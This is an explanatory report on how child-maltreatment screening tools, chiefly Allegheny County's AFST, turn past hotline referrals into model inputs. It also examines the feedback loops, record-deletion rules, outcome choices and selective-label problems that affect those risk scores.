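# Past Referrals as a Predictor in Child-Maltreatment Screening: Risk, Surveillance and Feedback

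## How a hotline referral becomes a record, a decision and a score

Child-protection agencies in the United States run hotlines that take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Each report is called a referral, and the agency decides whether to screen it in and send an investigator or screen it out and close it. Palmer, Font and colleagues (2023), in *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact*, cite estimates that 26% to 37% of American children are the subject of an investigation before they turn 18.

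Since 2016, some agencies have given their screeners a predictive risk model, a formula that uses administrative records to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a child's removal to foster care. A family's earlier referrals are among the inputs. The best documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using in August 2016. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people and received 15,768 referrals in 2017.

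### From the call to a finding

A referral in Allegheny County starts with a caller, who may be a teacher or doctor legally required to report, or a relative or neighbor who isn't. The screener records the allegation and the people involved: the child, the parents, the alleged perpetrator, other children in the home and other adults at the address. The screener then adds any missing household members and checks the names against the county's Data Warehouse, which links child-welfare records with jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and other files (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The record therefore exists before anyone has judged whether the allegation is true, and it adds a referral to the history of people the caller didn't complain about, such as a brother who lives in the house.

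State law then sorts the referral into one of two classes. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must start an investigation within 24 hours. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals cover the rest, such as less severe neglect, truancy and parental drug use, and the county decides whether to investigate. (Elsewhere in the country, "CPS" usually means the whole agency.) *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) examined a period from late 2019 in which about 82% of referrals were GPS. The AFST computes a score for both classes but can influence the screening decision only for GPS.

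For a GPS referral, the screener and supervisor can close it, open an investigation, or order a field screen, which is a visit to check on the child before they decide. Screeners closed 52% of the 116,436 GPS referrals they handled between April 2010 and May 2016, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). Past referrals could affect this decision even without a model. When the AFST went live, the county's rules called for a field screen whenever a family reached its fourth referral in two years without an investigation. The county dropped that rule in October 2019.

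A screened-out referral leaves a record of the date, the names and the allegation, but no finding on whether the allegation is true. The next screener can see this record, and the model can use it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that the model uses earlier reports because, "substantiated or not," they "have predictive power."

It is unclear how long these records last. According to the same 2019 document, unfounded reports are deleted from the case-management system after about 16 months, while founded ones stay for a little over five years or until the child turns 23, and the algorithm cannot use a report once it is deleted. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that since January 2015 the county has kept its own copy of referrals that the state database deletes, partly to inform later risk assessments. Both accounts could be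 true if the model has no access to the county's copies, but neither document makes clear whether it does. Anyone judging such a tool needs to know which rule the live model follows, because it determines how far back a referral can count against a family.

If the referral is screened in, an investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and must finish within 60 days. A CPS investigation ends with a finding on whether abuse occurred, and a substantiated allegation can put the perpetrator on ChildLine, the state registry. A GPS investigation assesses risk and safety and cannot put anyone on the registry. After either kind of investigation, the county may open a case, which brings services or continued monitoring, and a judge may order placement, the removal of the child from home. Each of these steps adds a dated entry to the files of the people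 named.

Some entries reflect office rules more than anything about the family. Until March 15, 2019, an investigation that reached its sixtieth day automatically became an open case; after that date, the default was not to open one. Early that same year, the intake office received hundreds of truancy hearing notices. It screened in almost all of them at first, then began screening them out. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had to adjust their analysis for changes like these, and a model trained on data from before and after them has the same problem.

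### From the record to a score

Training a predictive risk model means taking old referrals whose aftermath is known and finding the weights that best separate the children who later had the outcome from those who did not. Version 1 of the AFST (V1) used logistic regression, which has the form

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability, each $x$ is a fact from the record (say, the number of earlier referrals) and each $b$ is the weight that training assigns to it. A positive weight means that more of $x$ raises $p$. Nothing in the procedure depends on *why* earlier referrals go together with later placement. If they do, and no other variable already carries the same information, they get a weight.

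*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report for Version 2 (V2), describes one training run. The researchers started with 82,211 records, each describing one child in one referral between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated, because the model was meant to predict placement within two years of a screened-in referral. They attached 451 variables to each record, fitted the model on 70% of the records and held back the rest for testing. They used LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero, which left 126 variables in the model.

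The model outputs a probability, but screeners never see it. The developers ranked the children in the historical data by predicted probability and divided the ranking into 20 equal bands. A score of 20 means that a child falls in the top 5% of that ranking, and a score of 1 means the bottom 5%. Because the score is a rank, a score of 20 doesn't mean that a child is twice as likely to be placed as a child with a score of 10, and the score alone doesn't show how likely placement is.

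The model scores every child in the household, whether or not they are an alleged victim, and the screener sees only the highest score. The scale is built so that 15% of children score 18 to 20, but one such child is enough to put the whole referral in that range. If three children's scores were independent, the chance that at least one reached 18 would be $1 - 0.85^3$, or about 39%. Siblings share much of their history, so the true figure is lower, but using the highest score still raises referral scores, especially for large families. This probably helps explain why V2's high-risk category included 24% of referrals.

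If the county holds only demographic data on everyone named in a referral, the tool does not run and gives no score. This was true of about 10% of referrals in April 2017.

At both ends of the scale the county attaches a default decision to the score. The cut-offs have moved:

| In force from | Default: screen in | Default: screen out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 (V1) | Score of 18 or more ("mandatory screen-in") | None |
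| November 29, 2018 (V2) | Highest score 18–20, with a child aged 16 or younger | Highest score 10 or less, every child 12 or older |
| October 26, 2019 (V3, launched that July) | Highest score 18–20, with a child aged 16 or younger | Highest score 12 or less, every child 7 or older |

The county's documents disagree on whether 16-year-olds count for the high-risk protocol. Since V2, when a referral triggers a protocol, the screen shows the protocol's name instead of the score. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The 2019 version of the low-risk rule was looser than V2's. It covered about 9% of the children in GPS referrals over the following year, while V2's version had covered only 4% of referrals.

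Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), two of whom built the tool, report in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that investigators and caseworkers do not see the score. However, the intake office gave its field-screening unit access around 2018.

### What the accuracy figure means

Developers usually report accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen child who did not. In an example with six children, a court later placed two outside the home, and they had scored 17 and 8. The other four stayed home and had scored 12, 10, 5 and 3. Pairing each placed child with each child who stayed home gives eight pairs. The 17 is higher than all four scores in the other group, and the 8 is higher than only the 5 and the 3, so six of the eight pairs are in the right order and the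 AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. Vaithianathan and colleagues report 0.76 for V2.

AUC measures only how well a score ranks children, so it can be respectable even if most high scorers never have the outcome. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince calculated scores after the fact for GPS referrals from 2015 and early 2016, when screeners had no scores. Among investigated children who would have fallen under the high-risk protocol, 12% were placed outside the home within 180 days, against 4% under the low-risk protocol. The high-risk group's rate was three times as high, but about seven in eight children in that group were not placed in that time. The placement rate is higher over the two years that the model is meant to predict. The county's 2019 document puts it at about half for investigated children whom V1 scored as highest risk.

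The figure is also easy to inflate by accident. The V1 developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, after making sure that no child appeared in both the training and the test data. But siblings could still be split between the two sets, and they share parents and much of a file, so the model was partly tested on families it had been trained on. The county later revised the figure to 0.70. For V2, the developers kept all children from the same referral in the same set. A buyer should ask any vendor how the data were split and which outcome the AUC refers to. Here the outcome is placement, which is a court's decision and not a direct measure of harm.

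### Where such tools run in late 2026

Allegheny County still uses the AFST. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as a working tool but gives no version number. V3, which went live on July 23, 2019, was the most recent version when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in April 2024, so it is probably the one in use now.

Los Angeles County has used its Risk Stratification Model since August 2021 (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*). In July 2025 it began using the model for a new purpose, Enhanced Referral Review, which is described in an addendum to the same report (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026). In Colorado, Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties have comparable tools. The Douglas County project began with a 2017 feasibility study, which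 *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2019) describes. Northampton County, Pennsylvania, has launched its own decision aid for hotline screening.

Few places use predictive risk models so far. StateScoop reported in December 2025 that 21 state and local agencies attended a federal roundtable on the models, and that only the four from California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties using them. Oregon's status is less clear, because Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the state's Department of Human Services had halted use of an algorithm over concerns about its effect on Black families. Use of the models may well spread. The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) hosted the roundtable, and its March 2026 issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, promotes them.

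### How common a second referral is

Referral history matters more when many families are referred again, as most were in a study by Palmer and colleagues. It followed 43,419 children born in California in 2000 whose first investigation was for neglect alone and who stayed with their families or returned to them. By age 18, 64% had a new referral, 29% had a substantiated allegation and 16% had entered foster care. Among children first investigated as infants, about four in five had a new referral (79% to 83%, depending on how the first investigation ended). These children had more years in which to be referred again, but their new referrals also came sooner. Among all children who were referred again, the mean number of new referrals was five and the median was three.

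Allegheny County's figures for GPS referrals from 2010 to 2014 show that children whose referral was screened out were more likely to be referred again than those the county investigated, but less likely to be placed. Of the screened-out children, 53% had another referral within two years and 5% were placed, compared with 45% and 13% of those investigated. This is partly unsurprising, since screeners were trying to pick out the serious cases and placement normally follows an investigation. But it does mean that a count of referrals is a poor measure of severity. Vaithianathan and colleagues mention custody disputes as one situation that generates frequent calls about the same issue.

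Palmer and colleagues, one of whom helped build the AFST, interpret repeat referrals mainly as a sign of continuing danger. Where the records identified the reporters, 94% of re-referred children had a later referral from a different kind of source than the first, such as a teacher after a doctor, and a teacher cannot look up what the doctor reported. This is decent evidence against the idea that one hostile caller explains the pattern, but weaker evidence against the idea that scrutiny in general does. A child with five further referrals has five chances to be reported by a different kind of source, and an investigation can bring a family into contact with more professionals who have a duty to report. The study also has no comparison group of similar children who were not investigated.

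A family can have a long history of referrals because a child is in continuing danger, because many people are in a position to report on the family, or because the danger brought in people who now watch the family. The model gives the same history the same weight in each case.

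## How past referrals are turned into model inputs

Before a model can use a family's file, someone has to turn it into numbers, which means deciding whose history to count, which events to count and how far back to go. Allegheny County has published the variable lists for V1 and V2 of the AFST, so anyone can see what its developers decided. The public reports leave out the weights, but the county offers them on request. V3 may use a somewhat different list of variables.

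At least 31 of the 126 weighted variables that Vaithianathan and colleagues list for V2 describe earlier contact with the child-welfare system. A screened-out referral can change 15 of them.

| What the variable records | Number of variables | Whose history | Can a screened-out referral change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier referrals | 7 | The child being scored, other children, the alleged perpetrator, other adults | Yes |
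| Allegations in earlier referrals | 8 | The child being scored | Yes |
| Founded allegations | 2 | Other children | No |
| Case openings | 8 | Everyone named | No |
| Placements | 6 | The child being scored | No |

### Whose history counts

The AFST scores one child at a time. Everyone else on the referral has a role, such as parent, alleged perpetrator, other child or other adult, and the developers computed history separately for each role.

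V2 counts screened-out referrals for more people than V1 did. V1's placement model counted a screened-out referral only if it had named the child being scored. For everyone else on the referral, the model used a single count of referrals in the past 548 days that the county had accepted for service. V1 also had a second model, which predicted re-referral and did count the earlier referrals of parents and alleged perpetrators. V2 counts other children's referrals in the past 90 days and other adults' referrals in the past year, and flags whether the alleged perpetrator has any earlier referral.

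Suppose a neighbor reported a man two years ago over other children, and the county closed the referral without a visit. He has since moved in with a new partner, and a caller now names him as the alleged perpetrator in a referral about her daughter. The flag is 1, so his history counts toward the daughter's score. This could be useful, since a man who hurt one child may hurt another, but nobody checked whether he had hurt the children in the first referral.

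One event can also count more than once when a person has more than one role. If a mother is both parent and alleged perpetrator, a case the county opened on her four months ago goes into both the parent count and the perpetrator count. For other children, V2 uses an "aggregated" number of referrals. The developers don't specify whether one earlier referral that named three siblings adds one or three to this number. If it adds three, large families get higher counts from the same number of calls.

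Inputs based on past referrals depend on matching names to the right records. Allegheny County uses a probabilistic algorithm to find duplicate IDs, but its Department of Human Services acknowledged in 2019 that the algorithm misses some, and that a score can then omit the records under the second ID. Two families with the same history can therefore get different scores if the algorithm misses a duplicate ID in one family's records.

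### Which events count

V2 counts referrals and allegations as well as founded allegations, case openings and placements. Without the counts of referrals and allegations, a family with three screened-out referrals would have the same past-referral inputs as a family nobody had ever reported.

There is a reasonable case for counting referrals that were never investigated. Screeners make mistakes, and if they wrongly dismissed a dangerous situation three times, a model restricted to confirmed events would repeat the mistake. But unchecked allegations then count against people, including ones that an investigator would have found to be false.

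Restricting the inputs to substantiated allegations would also leave very little data. The large majority of referrals are GPS referrals, which lack a "very meaningful definition of substantiated maltreatment", according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2017 report. This may partly explain why founded allegations play such a small part in V2.

A more surprising gap is that no variable counts investigations. If the county investigated a family three times, found nothing and opened no case, the family has three referrals, no founded allegations and no case openings. A family with three screened-out referrals has the same numbers. The investigations presumably produced some evidence that the first family's children are safe, but none of the model's inputs capture it. A developer could easily fix this by adding a count of investigations that ended without a finding.

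V2 also counts allegations separately from referrals. A call with three allegations adds one to the child's referral count and three to the count of allegations in the past year. Seven other variables count the child's earlier referrals by type, including caregiver substance abuse, medical neglect, parent-child conflict and the child's own behavior. V2 counts earlier truancy and sexual abuse allegations only in the totals.

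### How far back the counts go

The developers divided history into windows of 90, 180, 365 and 548 days, so that recent events could carry a different weight from older ones. The length of the longest window is probably due in part to the county's software. Allegheny moved to its current case-management system in 2008, and the research data for V1 begin that September. The developers modeled referrals from April 2010 onward, so the earliest referrals had at most 19 months of recorded history.

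The windows are nested, so a new referral enters several inputs at once and leaves them one at a time. This is what happens in V2 to a screened-out referral that named the child being scored:

| Age of the referral | V2 inputs that still include it |
|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | Referral counts for 90, 365 and 548 days; allegation count for the past year; "any prior referral" flag; count for its allegation type, if V2 has one |
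| 91 to 365 days | Referral counts for 365 and 548 days; allegation count; flag; type count |
| 366 to 548 days | Referral count for 548 days; flag; type count |
| More than 548 days | Flag; type count |

The last row is new in V2. In V1's placement model, a screened-out referral had no further effect after 365 days, whereas in V2 it has an effect for as long as the record exists. When Vaithianathan and colleagues describe how the predictors changed, they mention the new allegation fields but not the undated flags.

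The meaning of an undated flag can also change as the database comes to cover more years. If V2's developers used the same records as V1's, which the dates suggest, then "any prior referral" in the training data covered a lookback period of between 19 months and six years. The live tool can look back further, as far as deletion rules allow. More families will have the flag, often for older events, but its weight is still based on the shorter period.

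### What a referral does to the probability

The weights in this example are invented, and the real ones could be quite different. Suppose a model starts a family at log-odds of −2.6, adds 0.25 if there is any prior referral, and adds another 0.35 for each referral in the past year. Putting the totals through the logistic formula gives:

| Referrals in the past year | Log-odds | Probability of placement |
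|---|---|---|
| None, and none earlier | −2.60 | 6.9% |
| One | −2.00 | 11.9% |
| Two | −1.65 | 16.1% |
| Three | −1.30 | 21.4% |

Three referrals roughly triple the probability, whether the county investigated all of them or none. After a year without a new referral, the counts return to zero but the flag stays, so the family's probability falls to 8.7%, still above the 6.9% for a family with no record.

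The same referral raises the predicted probability more for a family that already looks risky. If other facts in the record had put the starting log-odds at −1.0, the probability would be 26.9% with no prior referral and 40.1% with one. The referral adds 13 percentage points, compared with 5 for the family in the table.

Real weights would be harder to interpret than these because the inputs overlap. Suppose the model instead gave +0.50 to each referral in the past 365 days and −0.15 to each in the past 548 days. A recent referral falls in both windows and still adds 0.35, so the table would not change. But someone who saw only the second weight would conclude that referrals make a family safer.

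The 2017 report warns that "even researchers cannot interpret" V1's final list of variables and weights, since a strong predictor can drop out if another variable carries the same information. V1's developers started with more than 800 variables and cut them to 112 across the two models, using statistical cut-offs that they themselves called "rather arbitrary". (They describe V1 as a probit model, a close relative of logistic regression, while later county documents call it logistic.)

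A buyer can test how past referrals affect the score by taking a sample of real referrals, removing one earlier screened-out referral from every input that includes it, and computing the scores again. This is a better test than asking for a single weight. Allegheny could run it because its system stores every variable each time the tool runs.

### How well history predicts by itself

The developers of V1 tested whether a simple rule could replace the model. For each of several rules, they measured how many of the flagged referrals led to placement within two years, then used the model to select the same number of referrals.

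| Rule | Share of referrals flagged | Placed within two years | Placed, when the model picks the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two referrals in 365 days for anyone named | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| The same, and the current caller is a mandated reporter | 15% | 14% | 30% |
| A child under 7, and at least one referral in 365 days for anyone named | 13% | 14% | 31% |
| The current caller is a mandated reporter | 42% | 12% | 20% |

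Across all referrals, the two-year placement rate was 9.7%. The two-referral rule selects a group with about one and a half times that rate, and the model selects a group with nearly three times that rate. On these figures, the rule would identify about a third of later placements and the model nearly three in five. Recent referrals do predict placement, but a simple count of them is a weak predictor.

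The real gap between the rule and the model may be smaller than it appears, because the sibling overlap that inflated V1's published AUC could also have inflated the model's 27%. The overlap could not have helped the rule, which has no weights to fit.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the model relies on past referrals, because the referral counts are among its inputs. To find out, the developers would have had to refit the model without those counts and see how far the 27% fell. Anyone building such a tool should run that test, since it measures how much predictive performance would be lost by removing the counts.

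### Counting referrals without a model

Allegheny also wrote a referral count directly into its rules. At a family's fourth referral in two years, the county sent a worker to the home if it had not yet investigated. The 2017 report lists this rule in a field-screen policy that the county revised when it introduced the AFST. Under the previous policy, a child aged six or younger triggered the visit.

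The rule creates a feedback loop even without an algorithm. After screeners have dismissed three calls as too weak to pursue, they must pursue the fourth, whatever the caller alleges. The resulting visit can lead to an investigation, which can add a finding or an open case to the file. The rule makes sense as a safeguard because screeners may have missed something each time they dismissed a call, but a hostile relative who keeps calling can also trigger it.

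The rule was gentler than a model in two ways. The first three referrals had no effect under the rule, while in V2 the first referral already enters the score. An investigation also switched off the rule's trigger, while V2 still counts a referral after an investigation finds nothing.

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used similar thresholds. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) describes a category of "frequently encountered families", which included those with two or more reports in six months or four or more in two years. Pennsylvania now has a statewide policy on when counties may screen out GPS referrals, issued in a state bulletin that appears in RCPA's *Statewide General Protective Services Referrals*. That policy is also relevant to anyone checking Allegheny's current rules.

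### History inputs in other tools

Structured Decision Making (SDM), a risk assessment that workers fill in by hand, includes items on prior investigations. An item that counts investigations leaves out referrals the hotline screened out, so a family with only screened-out referrals should get no points for them. SDM is more lenient than V2 in this respect.

The 2017 report compares the two tools' performance. In a California validation of SDM, 13% of the highest-risk group went into care within 18 months. When the developers used V1 to pick out a highest-risk group of the same relative size in Allegheny, 36% went into care within two years. In both places, the figure for the lowest-risk group was 2%. But the follow-up periods and overall rates differed (the rates were 5% in California and 9% in Allegheny), so this is weak evidence about which tool is better and no evidence about which way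 of counting history is better.

The ACS model runs later in the process. According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the model scores families on the tenth day of an investigation and helps select about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for an extra quality review. It predicts substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months.

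In the 2019 version that Weiner and Chor describe, the history inputs included the total number of investigations, the number that were substantiated, and recent counts of both. This improves on V2's design in one respect, because the model can weight cleared and substantiated investigations differently. Another input was how long the agency had known the family, which measures contact and can only grow.

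The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) draws on an internal ACS audit that lists 279 variables, including the number of calls about a child and their length in minutes. A long call could mean a detailed account of abuse or a persistent caller. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) objects that contact without any finding also counts, so that surveillance "serves as its own justification." This describes the risk fairly, but the size of the effect depends on the weights, and a model that also includes the number of substantiated reports may give the total little weight.

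Both articles describe a model trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. ACS has since retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The city's disclosure describes the retrained model's inputs only as data on prior and current child-welfare involvement, so it is unclear whether they still include call length.

The Los Angeles and Douglas County tools share some developers with the AFST, but they may not count past referrals the same way, given how much changed between V1 and V2 of the AFST. A buyer should ask whether a screened-out referral enters the score, for which people, and when it stops counting.

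### When a record disappears

The county said in 2019 that deleted reports no longer count toward the score, but how much this protects a family depends on the type of referral. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Disposition and expunction of unfounded reports and general protective services reports* (2023) contains the main rules, while Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Review and Expunction of Central Registries and Reporting Records* (2024) covers substantiated abuse.

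| Type of referral | How long the state database keeps it |
|---|---|
| CPS, unfounded | 1 year after receipt |
| CPS, unfounded, but the county accepted the family for services | 1 year after the case closes |
| CPS, substantiated | Until the child turns 23 |
| GPS, invalid | 1 year after receipt |
| GPS, valid, no services | 10 years after receipt |
| GPS, valid, with services | 10 years after services end |

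For every type except substantiated CPS referrals, the state then has up to 120 days to delete the record. The ten-year periods end early if the youngest child turns 23.

The county's 2019 figure of five years and 120 days for founded reports matches an older rule for valid GPS referrals, which Pennsylvania Senate Republicans (2017) summarized when they proposed to replace it. The ten-year rule took effect in mid-2019, a few months after the county's document, so valid GPS referrals are now kept about twice as long as a reader of that document would think. The federal summary gives both one year and ten years for valid GPS referrals without services, but the statute sets the period at ten years.

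None of these categories clearly covers a screened-out referral. "Unfounded" is a finding about CPS referrals, which the county always investigates. "Valid" and "invalid" are the county's determinations about GPS referrals, and the statute doesn't specify whether closing a referral at the hotline counts as finding it invalid. If it does, the record should be deleted from the state database within about 16 months; otherwise, the statute sets no obvious limit.

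Deletion also affects the counts within each time window. An unfounded CPS referral without services is deleted between day 365 and day 485, so it drops out of the 548-day count early. If it was the child's only referral, the "any prior referral" flag should return to zero. But if the county accepts the family for services, the unfounded referral stays on file until at least a year after the case closes. The 2017 report notes that deletion had also left the older CPS records in the training data incomplete, so the developers fitted V1 to histories that were missing some referrals a screener at the time could have seen.

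Since mid-2019, the law has also let counties keep information that the state has deleted, for use in risk assessments and research. Penn State's *Issues Related to CPS Record Expungement from Statewide Information Systems* (2020) points out that counties don't have to do this and can't share the records with each other for these purposes. Allegheny County's 2019 assurance about deleted reports predates this change, so it may not cover the copies the county keeps.

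The Penn State brief argues for keeping more records. It cites research in which children with unsubstantiated reports faced risks of later victimization similar to those of children with substantiated reports. It also reports that deleting records had led agencies to investigate the same sexual abuse allegations several times. The second point is strong because repeat investigations are hard on children too. Rubin (2021), then head of Pennsylvania's child-welfare office, also asked legislators to remove the deletion requirement for certain CPS and GPS reports.

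One family in the invented example has a single old screened-out referral. If the tool uses only what remains in the state database, and the state treats the referral as invalid, the family's figure falls from 8.7% back to 6.9% after about 16 months. If the tool can use the county's own copies, the figure may stay at 8.7% indefinitely.

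## Choosing the outcome that the score predicts

The weight a model gives to past referrals depends on its target outcome, the later event it has to predict. Suppose that in one family, an incident that would worry a teacher or neighbor happens four times a year, and one in ten is reported. In a second family, such an incident happens once a year, but the family sees more professionals who are required to report, and the chance that one of them does is 40%. Both families average 0.4 referrals a year.

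If the target is another referral, a model will correctly give the two families the same score. It will look accurate even though its scores don't reflect that the first child goes through four times as many incidents. Anything that makes a family easier to report raises both the number of past referrals and the chance of another one. If the target didn't depend on reporting, past referrals would predict it less well, and training would probably give them a smaller weight.

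### The two models in version 1

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2017 report describes the ideal data as referrals after which the county did nothing, because later harm would then reflect only the danger the child was in. No agency has such data, so the developers predicted two outcomes, each tied to one decision. One model estimated the chance of another referral within two years if the county screened the child out, and the other estimated the chance of placement within two years if the county screened the child in.

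They also considered deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment, which are objective but too rare to model. Between April 2010 and February 2015, only 21 children had such an incident more than 50 days after a referral.

Screeners saw a single number, the highest score from either model for any child on the referral. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the example of an older child who scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one who scores 7 and 11. The screen would show 15 without indicating that it came from the re-referral model. Both scores were ranks, so a 15 meant the same position in either ranking, even though re-referral was far more common than placement. The "mandatory screen-in" rule used only the placement score, so the re-referral model could raise the number on the screen but could not trigger the rule.

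### Why version 2 dropped re-referral

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argued in 2019 that re-referral had been independent of the agency "because referrals come from the community." Screeners cannot make the referrals themselves, but how readily people in the community report a family can vary for reasons other than danger. At the end of 2014, for example, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and referrals rose. A family could become more likely to be referred again even if nothing had changed at home. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) point out in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* that the training data came from before the change, so the re-referral model could not take it into account.

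The model predicted re-referral well. Among the screened-out children whom V1 scored as highest risk, nine in ten had another referral within two years. It was dropped because of what the prediction meant. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that a high score could reflect a custody dispute, and that screeners found the high-scoring calls less convincing as cases to investigate. Racial disproportion is also greatest at the referral stage, so a model that predicts referrals tends to overrepresent Black children. The re-referral score also added nothing to the placement score when the developers compared both with hospital records of injuries.

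The hospital comparison is the strongest of these reasons because it alone checks the score against something outside the child-welfare system. The custody explanation is plausible, but the developers don't report how many high scores it explains. Internal politics probably mattered too. Chouldechova and colleagues write that the model never gained traction, largely because county leaders did not support it.

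V2 dropped re-referral as a target but kept past referrals as inputs. The meaning of those inputs therefore depends on how well placement serves as a target.

### How independent placement is

The county argues for predicting placement because a judge decides it after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the children and the county, which makes the decision "reasonably independent" of the agency. Chouldechova and colleagues add that screeners don't make placement decisions. If the score predicted substantiation instead, workers who saw a high score might substantiate the allegation because of it, and so make the prediction come true.

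Critics answer that placement is still an action the agency starts. A judge rules only on families the agency brings to court, normally after an investigation, and the agency supplies much of what the judge hears. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) describes an agency in a Midwestern state whose caseworkers give evidence and a recommendation, such as reunification or foster care, to the prosecutor's office and the judge. Pennsylvania's procedure may differ in its details. The developers accept that the concern is valid and write that models like theirs "may be predicting the risk of institutionalized or system response".

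The judge rules independently but does not choose which families reach court. A high score can prompt an investigation, which can lead to a placement that would have been much less likely if the referral had been screened out. If the county later retrains the model, that placement enters the training data. One way to gauge the court's influence is to measure how often judges refuse removals that the agency requests. If they almost never refuse, placement is close to being the agency's own decision.

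Placement is a better target than re-referral because it depends less on how easily a family is reported, but it still depends on this to some extent. The model predicts any placement within two years of the referral, including one that follows a later referral. Many investigated children are referred again in that time, and each new referral gives the county another chance to investigate and seek removal. A weight on past referrals in V2 can therefore still partly reflect how closely people watch a family.

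Placement also misses danger that the agency deals with in other ways. If a parent accepts treatment and the child stays home, the training data record no placement, just as they would for a false alarm. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, warn that screening on the risk of placement could lead an agency to investigate mainly cases that end in family separation, and to neglect children whom earlier help would have protected. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST, examines how design choices can act as policy decisions, and the choice of target is a clear example.

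Allegheny County has described the target in different ways. In 2024 its Department of Human Services wrote that the tool estimates the probability of safety issues so serious that a judge will order removal. On its current web page, the county describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years" and does not mention removal. The earlier description is more accurate, assuming the target hasn't changed since. A buyer should ask exactly which database field the model was trained to predict.

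### What the agency never observes

For each referral, the county sees what happens after the decision it made and never what would have happened after the other one. This is the problem of selective labels. Allegheny's re-referral and placement rates, given earlier, show why it matters:

| Decision on the referral | Another referral within two years | Placement within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 45% | 13% |
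| Screened out | 53% | 5% |

It would be easy to conclude that an investigation lowers the chance of another referral by 8 percentage points and raises the chance of placement by 8. But screeners chose whom to investigate, so the two groups differed from the start. The effect of investigation depends on how many of the investigated children would have had another referral if the county had left them alone, and nobody knows that number. Here are three invented values, all consistent with the table above:

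| Investigated children who would have had another referral without an investigation | Implied effect of investigating |
|---|---|
| 65% | Lowers re-referral by 20 points |
| 53% | Lowers re-referral by 8 points |
| 40% | Raises re-referral by 5 points |

The first row could be right if screeners are good at picking out families in continuing trouble. The last could be right if they screen out many repeat callers with minor complaints, and if an investigation brings a family to the attention of more people who report. Without further assumptions, the re-referral rate if the county had investigated nobody could be anywhere from about 27% to 77%. (Half of the children were screened out and 53% of them had another referral. For the other half, the figure could be anything from none to all.)

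The placement figures are just as ambiguous. According to the 2017 report, investigated children should have fewer placements than screened-out children if investigations prevent harm. But if many placements are inevitable, good screening should result in more placements among the investigated children.

V2 was trained only on investigated children, so its score estimates the chance of placement if the county investigates. The screener needs the score before deciding whether to investigate, including for kinds of families that the county has rarely investigated. As a partial check, Chouldechova and colleagues tested their placement models on screened-out children who were soon referred again and then investigated. The models still performed well in this preliminary analysis, but these children may not resemble the screened-out children who didn't come back to the county's attention.

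### Estimating risk if nobody investigates

A screener most needs to know what will happen to the child if nobody visits, and even a perfect estimate of placement after an investigation would leave that out. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) try to estimate it directly in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. An ordinary model fitted to all referrals estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the expected outcome given the recorded facts $X$, under whatever screeners decided. The counterfactual model estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid X]$, where $Y^0$ is the outcome the child would have after a screen-out.

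Getting from one to the other takes three assumptions. One family's investigation must not affect another family's outcome. Every kind of referral must have some chance of a screen-out. And the recorded facts must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, so that among referrals with the same record, the investigated children would have fared like the others if left alone. Then

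$$\mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T=0],$$

which means that a developer can estimate the risk by training on screened-out referrals only.

Testing such a model is harder, because the screened-out children are not typical of all children. Coston and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimate. To estimate the average risk without investigation, it takes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i)+\frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat{s}_0(X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

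where $\hat{s}_0$ is the model's predicted risk and $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated chance that screeners would investigate. The second term corrects the predictions using the errors on screened-out referrals. If screeners close only one in four referrals of some kind, each closed one counts four times, to stand in for the three they investigated. The estimate is sound if either the model of outcomes or the model of screeners' decisions is right.

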